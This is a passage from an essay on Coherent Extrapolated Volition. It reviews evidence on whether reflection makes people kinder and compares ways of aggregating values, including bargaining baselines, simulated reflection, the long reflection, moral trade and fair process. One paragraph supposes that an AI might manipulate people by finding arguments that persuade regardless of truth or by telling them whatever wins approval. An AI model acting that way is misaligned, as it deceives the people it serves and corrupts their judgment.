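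Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically become more extreme, and attributed this to the unusual setting and the briefing materials. Privacy can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado participants became more extreme in their anonymous answers too. Information alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because in earlier experiments people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all.

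An experiment in Finland helps to separate the effect of who people talk with from the effect of the rules they follow. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) divided people by their views on immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. All the groups had moderators and followed rules for fair discussion. The like-minded groups didn't become more extreme, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to each other. Good rules may therefore protect people from some of the effects of talking only with those who agree with them.

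This matters for the part of CEV about growing up together. If the predicted people meet their opponents and hear good arguments from them, the result may resemble the one in Dallas. If they choose their own company, it may be closer to the one in Colorado, with each group becoming kinder or crueller depending on how it started. Somebody has to decide which of these counts as growing up together, and the outcome could depend largely on that decision.

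### Does ethical argument change what people do?

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether an ethics class changes behaviour as well as opinions. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,143 university students to read about and then spend 50 minutes discussing either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

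The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52% to 45%, while the control group stayed at 52%. The researchers repeated the study with later classes, and students again bought less meat after the discussion.

It's impressive that less than an hour of discussion affected the students' lunch choices at all. However, they read an article arguing for vegetarianism, so the experiment shows that a moral argument can persuade people, but not what they would conclude after hearing every side. Although the lesson favoured animals, fewer than half of the students agreed with its conclusion.

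Ethicists are a useful comparison because they have spent their careers thinking about morality. In an earlier survey of American professors by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were about as likely as those professors to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. This gap between belief and behavior matters less for CEV than for everyday life, because the AI would act on what people want after reflection, even if they lack the willpower to do it themselves. But people who already care about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, so the survey doesn't prove that studying ethics changed their opinions.

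### Has history made people kinder?

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes the best-known optimistic case from history in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). Over the last few centuries, societies with very different traditions have moved towards treating people as equals and using less violence. They abolished slavery, stopped torturing suspects in court and gave women the vote. Huemer argues that the best explanation is that people are slowly discovering moral truths. Even if there are no moral truths, this trend is good news for CEV as long as people would keep moving in the same direction as they learned and thought more.

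That depends on what caused the changes. Abolition is probably the best example of change caused by moral argument. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable, but Seymour Drescher later showed that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807. Campaigners had persuaded a large part of the public to give up something that benefited their country. Even so, when Parliament freed most of the empire's slaves in the 1830s, it compensated the slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. Haitians had to win their freedom in a revolution, and the United States ended slavery only through a civil war.

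It is less clear whether moral argument caused the decline of judicial torture. Writers such as Cesare Beccaria attacked it in the eighteenth century, around the time European states abolished it, but the legal historian John Langbein argues that a change in the law of evidence mattered more. Courts had needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a serious crime. Once judges could impose lesser punishments on weaker evidence, they had much less need to torture anyone. On this account, courts stopped using torture mainly because it was no longer useful, which fits Habryka's view that much cruelty is a means to an end.

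Power also helps to explain why liberal values spread. Nazi Germany controlled most of Europe in the early 1940s and lost that control through military defeat, not persuasion. If it had won, historians today might be describing how humanity converged on quite different values. Althaus and colleagues also note that measures of democracy around the world have fallen since about 2004, so even the recent trend has been mixed.

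### What caused the worst atrocities?

Some historical evidence counts against the optimistic case. Althaus and colleagues examined the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 and judge that ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight, including the Taiping Rebellion and mass killing under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold, caused mainly by greed, and the First World War, caused mainly by competition between states. The ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all cases with more than 100,000 victims.

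These atrocities were more than outbursts of anger. Hitler and Lenin had set out their ideas in writing years before they took power, and their followers included many educated people who spent a lot of time discussing politics together. An optimist could say that the atrocities show what happens without reflection, since fanatics often refuse to reflect on their beliefs, but this history looks more like the Colorado experiment than like a lack of thought.

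The count also has limitations. The researchers define fanaticism to include a willingness to use any means, so it isn't surprising that they find it among people who committed mass murder. Some cases are also hard to classify. The United States encouraged the killing of at least 500,000 people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which could count as a crime of a liberal democracy or as the result of fanatical anti-communism. The researchers acknowledge that they made debatable choices and that every atrocity had several causes.

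More importantly for CEV, they counted only intentional killing since 1800. That leaves out accidental famines and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people by their estimate. Slave traders mostly wanted money and didn't care enough about the people they harmed. A list that included more of this kind of harm would make fanaticism look less dominant and indifference look worse. Indifference also drives Yudkowsky's 80/20 scenario.

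### Animals and digital minds

Althaus and colleagues also left out factory farming, although they call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time and estimate that it kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. Factory farming is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge and wealth make people kind. The countries that abolished slavery and judicial torture went on to build factory farms. Most people who buy the meat don't hate animals, but they like the taste and the price and mostly avoid thinking about how it is produced.

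Optimists often describe moral progress as the expansion of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies this expansion, argues that we can't assume it will continue until the circle includes all sentient beings. In *Moral Circle Expansion* (2021), he and the philosopher Eze Paez call for deliberate efforts to widen the circle, because failing to do so could harm enormous numbers of future beings. But they also cite evidence that concern for one excluded group tends to increase concern for others. The writer Gwern Branwen is more sceptical about the historical trend, and points out that modern societies have dropped some beings from the circle, such as gods and dead ancestors.

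The moral circle expanded in large part because enslaved people and women argued, organized and rebelled, which animals can't do. If earlier progress depended mainly on pressure from the people who were excluded, it may stop before it reaches animals, which is one reason some people want to include animals in the extrapolation base. If it depended mainly on sympathy and argument, most people may turn out to reject factory farming once they have thought about it properly.

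Public opinion gives some support to both views. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, far more than have stopped buying its products. In the institute's 2023 survey on AI, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI systems, and 69% supported a ban on developing them. A large minority is willing to extend rights to minds unlike their own, even before most people think such minds exist. But respondents didn't have to give anything up, and people may feel differently once giving digital minds rights means losing their labour.

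Digital minds, unlike animals, might be able to speak for themselves. But the people who build them could train them never to complain, or to insist that they enjoy their work. Any check on their actual welfare would then depend on people caring about them without being asked.

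## Which ways of settling on values would be safer?

Even if reflection made most people kinder, a few might still want others to suffer. Their influence would depend on how the AI combines people's values. Under one published version of CEV, 1% of humanity could have taken control of the whole future.

### How a cruel minority could win a negotiation

Arbital suggests settling disagreements between extrapolated people with a "parliamentary model", which Nick Bostrom sketched in 2009 for one person who can't choose between several ethical theories. The person imagines a parliament where delegates for each theory bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates have to act as if a randomly drawn vote will decide. This pretence stops 51% of the delegates from ignoring the other 49%.

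In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories. Each delegate could use most of their influence on whatever mattered most to them, so a few people who cared strongly about animals might be able to protect them from an indifferent majority.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) points out that the same rules would give enormous power to people who want to hurt others. The problem comes from the negotiation baseline, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Under these rules, the delegates treat the baseline as a lottery in which anyone might become dictator.

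Suppose that 99% of people would create a heaven, worth +1 to each of them, and 1% would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. An empty future is worth 0. Without a deal, the majority's delegates expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would prefer an empty future to this gamble. They would also let the 1% use every galaxy however it liked, as long as it gave up on hell.

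The cruel group could be much smaller if hell were worse. If hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the gamble becomes worse than nothing once the group makes up more than 1/(1 + *h*) of the population. If hell is a million times as bad, about 8,000 people out of eight billion would be enough. The deal could also be much worse than an empty future. If 1% of people threatened a hell worth −10,000, the majority would accept anything better than about −99. Cederborg imagines an AI that creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them all.

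A deal requires the fanatics to compromise. If they wanted exactly the opposite of what everyone else wanted, no deal could be better than the lottery for both sides. They would vote for the worst hell and lose, because the lottery isn't real. The dangerous fanatics are those who would settle for a lesser punishment if it were certain.

This bargaining problem is the flaw Yudkowsky conceded in 2023. He agreed that it was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot it, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

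### Two ways to protect people from the bargain

An obvious repair is to replace the lottery with a world in which the AI does nothing. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, proposed a version in which a randomly chosen person still picks the outcome, but only from outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. This rules out hell, so nobody can threaten the majority with it.

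Cederborg discusses this idea in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) and in the comments on the post. One commenter imagined fanatics and heretics who all like cake. The AI could give a fanatic eleven pieces and each heretic one, and they would all be better off, even though the fanatic resents the heretics getting any.

Cederborg replied with the example of Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that an AI which neglects this duty is evil. Bob would rather have no AI than let an evil one decide the fate of the world, whatever it gives him. Dave is a heretic and doesn't want to be punished. No outcome is acceptable to both of them, so the AI does nothing for anybody.

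The commenter doubted that Bob's view would survive extrapolation. But everyone like Bob would have to change his mind, and the commenter knew of a survey that cast doubt on this. Over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them.

Deadlock can also happen without hatred. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion want the AI to rebuild different temples from the same stones. Each thinks an AI that chooses the wrong temple is unethical and shouldn't be in charge. Almost nobody else minds which temple it rebuilds, but the disagreement between these two people is enough to block every outcome.

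A useless AI is much better than one that runs a hell, so this is a fairly safe way to fail. But the team would face intense pressure to relax the rule, especially if a rival were about to launch something worse. Cederborg expects that relaxing it until some outcome passed would give power back to the fanatics who are barely willing to accept a bribe.

He prefers to give each person a say over preferences that concern them. If a preference is about Steve, the AI ignores it unless it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics could still vote on other matters, but the AI would ignore their wish to see Steve burn. The same rule protects everyone else.

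This rule deals with the problem much more directly than changing the baseline does, but it needs a good definition of a preference "about Steve". Bob might say that his preference is about having a righteous AI rather than about Steve. An inquisitor might sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul, which sounds like concern for his well-being. Someone could also torment Steve by hurting minds he loves. Cederborg applies the rule to the people whose values the AI extrapolates, so it wouldn't protect the artificial people in Yudkowsky's "selfish bastards" scenario unless the AI extrapolated their values too.

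### Giving people better conditions in which to think

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise way to define an AI's goal in 2012. Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a process that will work out the right values instead of writing the values down, and Christiano tried to turn one such process into a formal definition:

1. Collect enough data about a particular person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of that person.
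2. Define a simulated environment in which the person has a computer of practically unlimited power and as much time as they want.
3. Let the person eventually write down a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome.
4. Tell the AI to maximize that utility function.

Running the simulation would take an impossible amount of computation, so the AI would instead make its best guess about the result, as a mathematician can form a view about a number without calculating every digit. The simulated person wouldn't have to think alone, because they could use the computer to create colleagues or even a whole society of thinkers.

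This would remove the need to hurry and give the person access to far more arguments than anyone could consider in a lifetime, but it wouldn't make a cruel person kind. If the designers chose a man who was glad that he hated Steve, he could spend a million years working out how to make Steve suffer. Even a kind person would have to choose colleagues and experiences, and those choices might change their values.

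Christiano later put more emphasis on the real world, and in 2021 he argued for separating deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition for power and resources. A group that stops to think may fall behind one that doesn't, and rivals may try to corrupt its thinking with propaganda. If trustworthy AI systems could protect each group's interests in the meantime, people could take as long as they liked to make up their minds. That would also weaken one of rulers' main reasons to be cruel.

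Wei Dai doubts that human judgment would be reliable even then. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai suspects that people do too. Human moral feelings developed among people who couldn't copy themselves or design new minds, and those feelings may lead to absurd conclusions when people can do both. Dai calls failures like this "human safety problems". Christiano's simulated person, alone with an almost unlimited computer, would be in a situation very unlike those in which human moral feelings developed.

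Manipulation is another of these problems. An AI trying to corrupt people might find arguments that persuade almost anyone, true or not. Even a helpful AI might manipulate people by accident if it learned to tell them whatever won their approval. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists these dangers among the problems that need explaining to a wider audience, along with the fear that status games exaggerate random parts of human morality.

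Separating deliberation from competition could protect people from their rivals but not from themselves. *The Long (Self-)Correction* warns that people tend to be too optimistic about partial solutions, such as making AIs obedient to humans or getting the right people to win the AI race.

### Could a whole society stop and think?

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period in which a secure humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Humanity would first have to reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Ord suggests a reflection lasting centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill has mentioned a million.

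In a long reflection, unlike a simulation, real people could object along the way, for example by arguing against a movement that was turning nasty. It would also last long enough for several revolutions in moral opinion, so no single generation's prejudices would have to decide the outcome.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that a society can't simply pause irreversible change. Within a few decades, small choices by many people add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a "world government". People might also grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

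Commenters in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the post, pointed out that societies changed very slowly for most of history. One thought a long reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out irreversible ones and people kept looking for the truth. Another doubted that anyone could ban anti-ageing treatments for a thousand years while philosophers decided whether people ought to live forever.

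Allowing most changes would make a long reflection more realistic, but someone would still need enough power to stop anyone from settling the stars before it ended. A cruel faction would be tempted to seize that power. A movement like China's Cultural Revolution could do far more damage if it captured a world government, especially if it then declared that humanity had finished reflecting.

### Would people converge, or trade?

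MacAskill is now less hopeful that everyone will reach the same conclusion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that even under good conditions, most people probably won't both converge on the right values and be motivated to act on them.

People with different moral views agree about a lot, but mainly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but after 100 miles even small differences in direction would leave them far apart. For example, Carlsmith's classical and negative utilitarians agree about most everyday choices but might want very different universes.

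People may also ignore what their reflective selves tell them. You might suspect that, after years of ethical thought, you would give the money for your partner's birthday present to strangers, but you would probably still buy the present now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people choosing AI advisors to politicians, who hire people to help them carry out their views, not to tell them their views are wrong.

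They are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that each thinks improves the world. For example, people who want a fairly ordinary utopia might take the Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies. Each side would get almost everything it wanted. Trade could also help victims whom most people ignore. If treating digital minds well is cheap, a minority that cares about them could pay the majority to do it.

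Trade works best when people are indifferent to one another's goals. Followers of rival gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Bob is even harder to trade with. If he regards tolerating heretics as a sin, he may see any payment for it as a bribe.

Trade also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob is now an animal lover and Alice doesn't care about animals. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if suffering matters more than happiness, or is much easier to produce, carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, says the future could end up worse than nothing. They admit they haven't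 studied threats in much depth, and they aren't sure everyone would agree to a legal system that banned threats.

Kind people are at a disadvantage in bargaining because extortionists can threaten what they care about, and because they are less willing to make threats themselves. The negotiation baseline matters for the same reason. If Alice's fallback is a world in which she can torture animals at will, she will get a better deal than if her fallback is a world in which she can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think that partial agreement followed by trade is the most likely route to a very good future. MacAskill used to think that a future in which humanity survives would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average, but he raised his estimate to 5–10%, partly because of the arguments about trade.

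### Fair to whom?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, doesn't expect people's moral beliefs to converge. In a 2020 paper he argued that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. These principles might come from ideas that many cultures already share, such as human rights, from voting, or from asking what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what position they will have in society.

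Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in experiments published in 2023. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow in a tree-harvesting game where some players had much better land than others. Those who didn't know their own position more often told the AI to help the worst-off player. In a 2025 paper, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes, because the people affected by an AI are owed a justification they can accept. They argue that making an AI helpful or obedient to its user doesn't provide that justification.

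The veil of ignorance should discourage a lot of cruelty, because someone who might turn out to be a heretic has a strong reason not to vote for burning heretics. It does less to restrain the kind of fanatic the philosopher R. M. Hare described in the 1960s, a Nazi so sincere that he would want to be killed if he discovered he was Jewish. Real negotiators also know who they are, and a powerful group may refuse to pretend otherwise.

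A process that is fair to humans can also be terrible for other beings. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose very different rules if they might turn out to be one of the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day. But someone has to decide in advance whether they could turn out to be chickens, and Rawls left animals out of his theory of justice.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends leaving animals out of CEV partly on grounds of fairness between humans. If you care about animals and most people don't, he thinks you can reasonably spend some of your share of influence protecting them. He also notes that animals can't sponsor the project or withdraw their political support. This helps explain why humans might agree to exclude animals, but it is an odd reason to think excluding them is right. Uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support either, yet he includes them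 because ignoring powerless people would make you a "jerk".

The philosopher Adrià Moret proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He argues that this would greatly reduce the risk of an AI causing suffering on an astronomical scale. A pig's interests, for example, would count from the start, whether or not humans cared about them.

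Yudkowsky fears that people would regret including animals in the extrapolation, and imagines the animals choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. It isn't clear what a pig would want if it understood moral philosophy, or whether the resulting mind would still be much like the pig's. Also, if every sentient being had an equal vote, insects might outvote everyone else, and anyone who could copy digital minds could manufacture a majority.

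Cederborg's rule suggests a more modest way to include animals. The AI could refuse to count hostile preferences about any sentient being without giving every insect a vote. An AI could work out that a pig would rather not be in pain, even if the pig can't understand philosophy. Designers would have to build in this protection themselves, which Yudkowsky regarded as imposing their own values on everyone else. But limiting the extrapolation base to humans also imposes a view about who matters.

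| Procedure | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with a random-dictator baseline | A narrow majority ignoring everyone else | A tiny cruel group can demand almost anything |
| Bargaining from a world without the AI | Threats to use the AI to hurt people | One person who refuses every deal can block them all |
| A say over preferences about oneself | Other people's hostile wishes | Which preferences count, and who protects beings not yet created |
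| Simulated reflection | Haste and ignorance | Whose mind to simulate, and whether it stays sane and kind |
| Separating deliberation from competition | Pressure from rivals | People who corrupt their own values or never reflect |
| Long reflection | Rushing into irreversible mistakes | Who enforces it, and who decides when it ends |
| Moral trade | Fights between people whose goals are compatible | Extortion, and fanatics who won't trade |
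| Fair process among humans | One group imposing its morality on the rest | Animals and digital minds |
| Extrapolating all sentient beings | Humans ignoring other minds | What an extrapolated animal would want, and how to count votes |
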